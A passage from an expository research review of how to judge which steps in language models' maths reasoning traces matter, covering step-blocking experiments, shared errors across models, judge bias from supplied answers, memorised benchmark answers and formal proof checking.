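They call this the step's advantage. It compares the same attempt before and after a step, whereas GRPO's advantage compares whole attempts with each other. They estimated it from 50 continuations at every step, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps were consequential in maths solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

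Two sentences from one geometry solution show that reading a solution is a poor way to judge which steps affect the answer. In the first, the model wrote that there might be an error in "the problem setup" and that it would check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. In the second, it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong. That sentence led it to find a sign error and raised its chance of reaching the same answer from about 52% to 94%.

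Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate of a step's importance, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the labels. The researchers estimated the best achievable score by comparing one half of the continuations with the other. Without special training, the best judge model scored one-ninth of that limit. They then trained models to predict importance. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the estimated limit. In correct solutions the figure was 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%. Part of the success on wrong solutions may have been easy, because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer.

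Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar result with a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a different criterion. The judge was used to classify sentences as important or removable, and its answers were checked against the results of deletion. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting sentences in the order set by its ranking left more sentences at the end of the search than deleting them in random order, for all five models on both sets of problems. Small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activations were right at least 80% of the time. That comparison favours the classifiers, because they had training examples and the judge had none. However, classifiers trained on the text of the steps also did worse than those trained on activations.

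These results raise a concern about AutoRubric, because its extracting model works from correct traces, where the models Du and colleagues tested made their worst predictions. But the extracting model is larger than those models, and its task is somewhat different, since it reads several traces together and is given the answer.

Advantage also differs from necessity. Du and colleagues give the example of a capable model evaluating a logical expression. Every attempt works out a certain part of the expression and every attempt is right, so writing that part down doesn't change the model's prospects. Its advantage is zero even though the solution needs it. The same thing happens to some degree with any step that the model was likely to take anyway. If the model takes step $a$ next with probability $p$, then

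$$A(s,a)=(1-p)\,\bigl[P(\text{same answer}\mid s,a)-P(\text{same answer}\mid s,\text{another step})\bigr].$$

Suppose the model takes the step 95% of the time, and that taking another step would lower its chance of success from 90% to 10%. The model's success depends heavily on the step, but the step's advantage is only 0.05 × 80, or 4 percentage points, which is too small to count as consequential. Advantage identifies surprising steps, while recurrence identifies predictable ones. A judge that cannot find the surprising steps might still recognise the predictable ones, but nothing in these experiments shows that it could tell which predictable steps the model needs and which it usually writes but could do without.

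### How often a step appears and how much it does

The most direct way to test the AutoRubric assumption would be to block steps one at a time, choosing steps that range from rare to common, and see whether blocking the more common ones lowers accuracy more. None of the experiments above was designed to do this. The closest experiment is in another part of Macar and colleagues' work, on a model that reads résumés and decides whether to interview the candidate.

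One study of hiring decisions generated 500 traces for each résumé under each of several names, grouped similar sentences into clusters, and used resampling to measure how much each cluster changed the chance of a "yes". It then compared these effects with how much more often each cluster appeared for names suggesting a Black woman than a white man. The correlation was 0.25, so the differences in frequency accounted for about 6% of the variation in effects. This is evidence of a weak link between frequency and influence. However, the study compared two groups of candidates, and a hiring decision has no correct answer to check.

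In the same experiment, traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the outcome was already determined by then. This result is easier to apply to maths, where the closing line of a trace probably has little effect for the same reason.

The upper bound derived earlier implies that blocking a rare step can lower the model's accuracy only slightly, so a full comparison would be most informative about steps that recur in nearly every correct trace.

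### Blocking a shared step

The rejection method described for 9900 gives a fairly direct test of whether a shared step is necessary for the model. Suppose a researcher samples 100 ordinary attempts at the problem, and 80 are correct, all of which contain the step. The researcher then samples another 100 from the same prompt with the step blocked. All 100 of these count, including any that never reach an answer, because leaving those out would overstate how well the model does without the step.

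If 76 of the blocked attempts are correct, the step is probably replaceable. With 100 attempts in each group, a drop of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could range from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 15. Estimating the effect to within 3 points would take roughly 1,500 attempts in each group. If only 12 are correct, the loss is between about 58 and 78 points, and this model evidently relies on being able to write the step.

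A few checks make either result easier to interpret. Repeated rejections might confuse the model whatever the program blocks, so the researcher should also block an equally common sentence that the solution doesn't need, such as the restated question. If the score again falls to 12, the interruptions caused the drop. The researcher should also read some of the 76 successes, because some may have used 9900 without writing it. The program needs a precise description of the step, since the model can still reach 9900 through 99 × 100 if the program blocks only "adds 99 to 9801".

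A score of 12 can also mean that the model could follow another route but fails to find one, as happened with the unused openings in Zhou and Li's number puzzles. To test this, the researcher could supply "99 + 1 = 100" as the first line and still block 9900. If the score recovers, the model was missing only the idea for the first step.

AutoRubric produced about 90,000 checkpoints, so testing each one with 100 blocked attempts would take about 9 million attempts, compared with the 311,000 it took to write them. Testing a random sample of a few hundred checkpoints would be feasible and would give a reasonable estimate of how many of the 90,000 the model can do without.

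Even a large drop doesn't prove that 9900 is logically necessary, because a single sound attempt among the 12 that really avoids 9900 would show that the problem can be solved without it.

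## Shared errors and remembered answers

Blocking a step shows whether a model relies on it, but not whether the step is true. A model that knows only one way to simplify a fraction will do worse when that method is blocked, even if the method is wrong. AutoRubric's two safeguards against wrong steps, the answer check and the instruction to leave out wrong calculations, can both fail when many traces that reach the correct answer contain the same mistake.

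### How a wrong step passes the answer check

A wrong step can appear in a trace with a correct answer because the answer doesn't depend on it, because another error cancels it, or because the model reached the answer without using it.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a study of bad reasoning that ends in right answers, gives the example of a trace that finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but still gets the right answer because the question asks only for |*x*|. Models also write wrong steps and then abandon them, as in the earlier problem about binary digits, where the trace starts with a shortcut towards 20 and later replaces it. If most correct traces begin with the same false start, it has high recurrence.

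Abandoned errors are common. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 steps. Language models linked each step to the earlier ones it builds on and marked the maths and science steps as right or wrong. In the models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The links are based on the text, so they may miss influence that the text doesn't show.

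Two errors can cancel and leave a correct answer. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves the right value, 1/4, even though each deletion is a mistake by itself. Removing the 6 from 16 reduces the numerator to 1, dividing it by 16, and removing the 6 from 64 reduces the denominator to 4, also dividing it by 16. The mistakes cancel because both divide by the same number.

If a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes in all eight of its attempts, all eight pass the answer check and the false rule has a recurrence of 100%. The rule fails on 17/74, where striking out the sevens also gives 1/4, or 0.25, but the correct value is about 0.23. The deletions divide the numerator by 17 and the denominator by 18.5, whereas in 16/64 they divide both by 16.

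The rule hardly ever works. If the numerator has digits *a* and *b*, and the denominator has digits *b* and *c*, striking out *b* gives the right value only when

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c}=\frac{a}{c},\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\,(9a+b)=10ab.$$

There are 360 fractions less than 1, containing no zeros, in which a two-digit numerator ends with the digit that begins a two-digit denominator. Cancelling the shared digit gives the correct value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a problem set happened to contain only these four, the cancelling rule would appear to work every time.

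An answer check can also pass wrong steps because the answer key is wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. Checking against such answers rejects sound traces and passes those that make the same mistake as the key.

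After correcting or removing such questions, they collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. That count is uncertain because physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately and agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

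### A judge that knows the answer

A capable model would recognise striking out digits as a false rule, but errors in harder problems are less conspicuous. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the right answer. Knowing the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. (This is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed.)

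Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0. Knowing the answer therefore did not detectably help in finding the errors that checking the final answer would miss.

A further experiment showed how strongly the supplied answer influences a judge. The researchers gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and said those answers were correct. The share flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the models had the true answer. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer as the correct one for 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning.

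In a separate test, Ling and colleagues asked four models to find three types of faulty step. Giving the models the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type.

AutoRubric's extracting model is in much the same position, because it has the answer and every trace it reads reaches that answer. It can also compare the traces, but this won't reveal an error they all make.

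### How often samples and models fail together

CRAFT depends on flawed steps being specific to one sample. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured a related property of final answers, the correlation between the errors of two attempts. The correlation is 1 if the attempts always fail on the same problems and 0 if one attempt's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from one family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Part of this correlation arises because some problems are harder than others.

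Two failed attempts at the same problem can give different wrong answers, which would harm a vote less than matching ones. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) tested geometry models that could write their solutions in four formats. When two formats were both wrong, their answers matched 34% to 40% of the time. All four gave the same wrong answer on 2.5% to 4.9% of the problems.

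The overlap can be much greater when there are only a few possible answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. A few of the hardest questions referred to documents the models had not received, so some of the shared errors may have come from the test.

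Liu also counted how often four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) all agreed on a wrong answer. In results from July 2026, this happened on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 0 of 530 maths problems.

Unanimous errors evidently do occur in maths, so the zero needs some caution. The same paper reports unanimous error rates on individual benchmarks of 0.4% on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems), 1.4% on GSM8K and 4.0% on OlympiadBench, compared with 3.0% on GPQA. Some of these may be marking errors, as two of the six GPQA cases were.

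The rate of six in 198 also understates the risk of trusting a unanimous panel. The four models were right on only 76.9% of the GPQA questions where they all agreed, which implies they agreed on just 26 of the 198. On MATH-500, they were right on 99.5% of the questions where they all agreed. A unanimous answer was therefore very strong evidence on MATH-500 but fairly weak evidence on GPQA.

### When agreement certifies an answer

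Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive a condition under which agreement guarantees a right answer. Let $p$ be the share of a model's samples that give the right answer in the long run, and let $\beta$ be the share that give the most common wrong one. The errors are diffuse at level $L$ if

$$\beta\le\frac{1-p}{L}.$$

If the most common answer is wrong, its share is $\beta$, which cannot exceed $1/L$. Any answer with a share above $1/L$ must therefore be right. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the errors, $L$ is 2, and agreement above 50% guarantees that the answer is right. If all the errors can fall on one wrong answer, $L$ is 1, and no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right. For example, a model that always strikes out repeated digits will answer 1/4 for 17/74 every time.

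The condition is hard to use because estimating $L$ requires problems with known answers. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated $L$ for three models that answer questions about charts, using only the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The medians ranged from 1.33 to 1.50, which would put the threshold between 67% and 75%. Since these are medians, about half of the questions would need a higher threshold. The condition also applies to long-run shares, and the top answer in a sample of eight tends to have a larger share than its long-run share.

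Rewarding agreement can also make it weaker evidence. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, accuracy fell in all five runs. They explain that this kind of training concentrates a model's errors on fewer answers, so agreement rises on wrong answers too.

Other training methods can have a similar effect. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, studied self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the predictions it makes when also given a worked solution. The usual version pushes the model strongly towards those predictions, even where it would give them low probability without the solution. Their version, GeoSD, pushes less in those places and limits how much the model changes overall.

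They then sampled 16 solutions to each problem in competition sets outside the training data. For GeoSD, the most common answer was right 60% of the time when agreement was just above 0.6, and 89% of the time at the highest levels of agreement. For the usual version, accuracy fell from 53% to 43% over the same range, so answers with stronger agreement were less reliable. AutoRubric uses reinforcement learning for its warm-up, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they do show that the same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracy after different training.

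### Why a second model family helps only a little

Using models from several families is an obvious remedy for shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether short claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then the share that both accept is

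$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For example, if each model accepts 20% of the false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the model from another family accepts 25%, the figure rises to 9.5%, which cancels most of the benefit.

The measured results were similar. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy is therefore at least as important as its being unrelated to the first.

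This is consistent with Liu, who found that a panel of four model families chose right answers more often than repeated samples from one model. Wrong answers to a worked problem can differ from one another and be outvoted, whereas any two models that wrongly accept a false claim give the same answer.

### From shared answers to shared steps

All of these studies count answers or verdicts, so they don't measure shared errors in the reasoning behind a correct answer. AutoRubric discards traces with wrong answers, but the traces it keeps can still share faulty steps. CRAFT does not check answers, so it is exposed to both kinds of error.

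*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge model to compare pairs of failed traces on 127 maths problems. Pairs with the same wrong answer tended to have the same underlying error more often than pairs with different wrong answers. Agreement on a wrong answer is therefore a reasonable sign of a shared wrong step. Correct traces all have the same answer whatever errors they contain, so matching answers can't be used to identify shared errors among them.

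In one of Liu's unanimous GPQA errors, all four models answered 2,500 when asked to count a particle's revolutions in an accelerator. The reference answer is 3,536, which is larger by a factor of √2. This suggests that the models shared an assumption in setting up the problem rather than making four separate arithmetic slips. In another, all four gave an energy per mole where the reference answer is per gram, so the shared step was a convention about units.

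*V-REX* (2025) broke visual reasoning tasks into chains of questions and tested six model families on each intermediate step. On the hard tasks, most families failed at the same positions in the chain. The researchers had defined hard tasks by failures on intermediate steps, so some overlap was inevitable, but that alone would not explain why the failures clustered at particular positions. The analysis doesn't show whether the families gave the same wrong answers at those positions.

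Sometimes correct traces have quite different flaws. The "Miracle Steps" paper gives a problem that asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b)=32ab.$$

The only answer is the pair *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1, and three models reached it with flawed reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair by trial and asserted that there were no others, GPT-5 ignored a case where a denominator is zero, and o4-mini made a mistake in a substitution. Keeping only the steps these traces share would remove all three flaws, because each occurs in just one trace. But the remaining steps might not include a sound proof that the pair is the only one, which a solution requires.

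None of these studies counts how often several correct traces for one problem contain the same wrong step, and that number is needed to judge AutoRubric. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT can amplify shared mistakes on hard problems, and they say that drawing more traces reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

Sampling more traces helps only if the model makes the mistake in fewer than half of its traces. If a mistake appears in 40% of a model's traces, it will be in most of the traces in about a third of samples of five, but in few samples of fifty-one. At 60%, it will be in most of the traces in 68% of samples of five and about 93% of samples of fifty-one, so drawing more traces makes the mistake look better supported.

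### Miracle steps

Remembered answers are a different problem, because they remove the connection between the steps and the answer. The "Miracle Steps" paper looked for right answers with unsound reasoning in the output of a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with an answer-only reward. Four annotators checked four traces for each of 170 maths problems, apart from a few that they set aside, and sorted the flawed ones into six types:

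| Type of flaw | Example | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule true for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right value after a confused passage, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and it happens to be | 18 |
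| Outcome irrelevance | Gets the sign of *x* wrong when only its size matters | 15 |

Many of these traces contain no false statements. If a trace goes from three tested cases to a true rule without a proof, a check for false statements would not detect the omission.

One trace in the paper contains three of the flaws. The problem is to find two functions, *f* and *g*. After two failed attempts, the model suddenly writes the correct solution, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1. It checks only the case *n* = 1 and writes that the solution is valid for every *n*. It then calculates *f*²(*n*) as *n*² instead of *n*, but this error doesn't affect the answer.

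This trace would get full marks on a checkpoint that reads "finds *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1". The confused passages before the jump probably differ between samples, so comparing traces would remove them, but the unexplained solution would appear in every correct trace and become a checkpoint.

The researchers suspected that the model remembered such answers from its training data. To test this, they made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of traces with miracle steps and 63% of traces with other flaws.

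The researchers call this a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. With 64 guesses, a model may find the answer by luck if it is a small whole number. A model may also work out an easy answer internally without writing anything down. The difference between 83% and 63% is harder to explain by lucky guessing alone, but it could arise if miracle steps were more common on problems with guessable answers.

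### A reward for sound derivations

To discourage these flaws, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. They told it to use criteria that suit any valid method and to require an explicit link between each step and the next, so that a sudden jump to the answer would lose marks. They then trained a small model to score traces against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and its score replaced the answer-only reward. Unlike AutoRubric, this method does not involve finding steps that several traces share.

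The main test used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. On this measure, called Verified Pass@1024, answer-only training reached 26.7% and rubric training 62.6%. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were about 58% and 84%.

With so many attempts, one wrongly accepted solution is enough to count a problem as solved. In a comparison with human annotators, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 flawed solutions and rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. Eight of the nine flawed solutions it accepted came from the answer-only model, so wrong acceptances are more likely to have narrowed the gap than to have created it.

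Rubric training also changed how often different flaws appeared. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for a slip in a side calculation or a final check.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its problems were in the model's training data. Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the training reward was unrelated to whether their answers were right, which is evidence that contamination affects well-known maths benchmarks.

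*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of this improvement to contamination. The paper audits MATH-500 and introduces a new benchmark that the models could not have seen. On the new problems, only rewards for correct answers produced consistent gains.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a model remembers a problem. The model receives only the first part of a question and has to continue it. If it reproduces the missing part and then gives the right answer, it has very probably seen the problem before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of contamination, while the LLaMA and OLMo models tested did not. On LiveMathBench, used for contrast, the misdirected rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B little or not at all.

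The "Miracle Steps" experiments also used a Qwen3 model, and MATH-500 was one of their test sets. This makes the memory explanation more plausible there, although *Spurious Rewards Paradox* tested a larger model. The completion test can miss some remembered answers, because a model may have learned the answer from a differently worded copy of the problem and so fail to reproduce the benchmark's text.

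### Why remembered answers produce uniform but idle steps

If a problem and its answer appeared in the training data, a worked solution may well have appeared with them. A model that has learned all three can repeat the solution in every sample, so its steps appear in nearly 100% of samples. If the model would give the same answer without those steps, they are not needed to reach it, however often they appear.

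Memory also stops the answer check from removing mistakes. Suppose that a model makes a certain slip in 30% of its attempts. If the answer depends on the working, the slip produces wrong answers, and few correct traces contain it. If the model remembers the answer, the slip makes no difference to $C$, the event that the answer is right, so

$$P(\text{slip}\mid C)=P(\text{slip})=0.3.$$

Recurrence measures only how often the model writes a step. An error that the model makes every time would have the same 100% recurrence as a sound step that it writes every time.

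An idle step can still be logically necessary. A model that recites a correct proof from memory writes every step the proof needs, even if its answer doesn't depend on them. A reader would need those steps to check the answer, so a reward for removing them as idle would make the trace worse.

### Changing the problem

Changing the numbers in a problem is a simple test for both coincidence and memory. In the earlier cookie problem, Henry has 110 cookies left and the answer, last year's number, is 50. If we change the 110 to 130, a model that works backwards will get the new answer, 60, but one that relies on memory may still answer 50.

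A model may do worse on changed problems because the new numbers are harder to work with, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that it remembered the original answers. A fairer test compares the changed problems with others of similar difficulty that the model has certainly not seen. Someone also has to work out the new answers, which is easy when a program generates the problems and much harder when they involve a proof or a geometry diagram.

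A tester who suspects a step has to apply that step to the new numbers, not just check the model's new answer. A model might strike out the sixes in 16/64 but use ordinary division on 17/74. Its second answer would be right, and the tester would miss the false rule in the first solution. The rule also has to fail on the new numbers, so 26/65 wouldn't work, because striking out the sixes there gives 2/5, which is correct.

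Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't expose an error that never affects the answer. If the correct value of *x* changes from 5 to 7 and the trace gives −7, its answer for |*x*| is still right. Asking about an intermediate result can catch such errors. Here, asking for *x* instead of |*x*| reveals the wrong sign.

### Checking the steps formally

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from definitions and results already proved. It would reject a general rule for striking out digits, a division by *x* without a proof that *x* isn't zero, and a claim about all *n* that rests on three cases. It would catch most of the flaws in the table, no matter how many traces share them.

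Translating a trace into a formal proof can hide its errors. The statement 16/64 = 1/4 is true, and a proof checker can confirm it by calculation. If the program or person translating the trace writes only that statement, the checker accepts it, and the translation omits the false rule of cancelling the 6s. It can also omit an abandoned attempt or a mistaken side remark, because the finished proof doesn't need either. If the translation misstates the problem, the proof can be valid but answer a different question.

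Formal checking doesn't show where an answer came from. If a model remembers the answer and then writes a sound proof of it, the proof passes, as it should if the aim is to reward sound reasoning. But a true step that contributes nothing also passes, so the check cannot show that the model needs any particular step.

### Asking another model and withholding steps

Traces from a second model family can expose a habit or slip peculiar to one model, and the second family may not have been trained on the same benchmark. But this check misses errors that the families share, such as the unanimous GPQA errors, where all four families applied the same conventions. Models from different companies may also have learned from the same public problems and solutions. If every family writes the same step, consulting a textbook or an expert may be more informative than adding a fifth model.

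The most direct way to test whether a step is idle is to withhold it. The answer-only test used for miracle steps withholds all the working at once. If the model still gives the right answer at its first attempt, a step's high recurrence is weak evidence that the model needed it for that problem. The tester can then exclude the problem, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they kept only problems that a model usually got wrong without a reasoning trace.

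A model that fails without written working may still write some steps that don't affect its answer, so the tester would have to block each step in turn, as in the experiment with 9900. But a false step can pass that test. If a model can simplify 16/64 only by striking out the sixes, blocking that step lowers its accuracy, so the step counts as necessary for the model even though the rule behind it is false.
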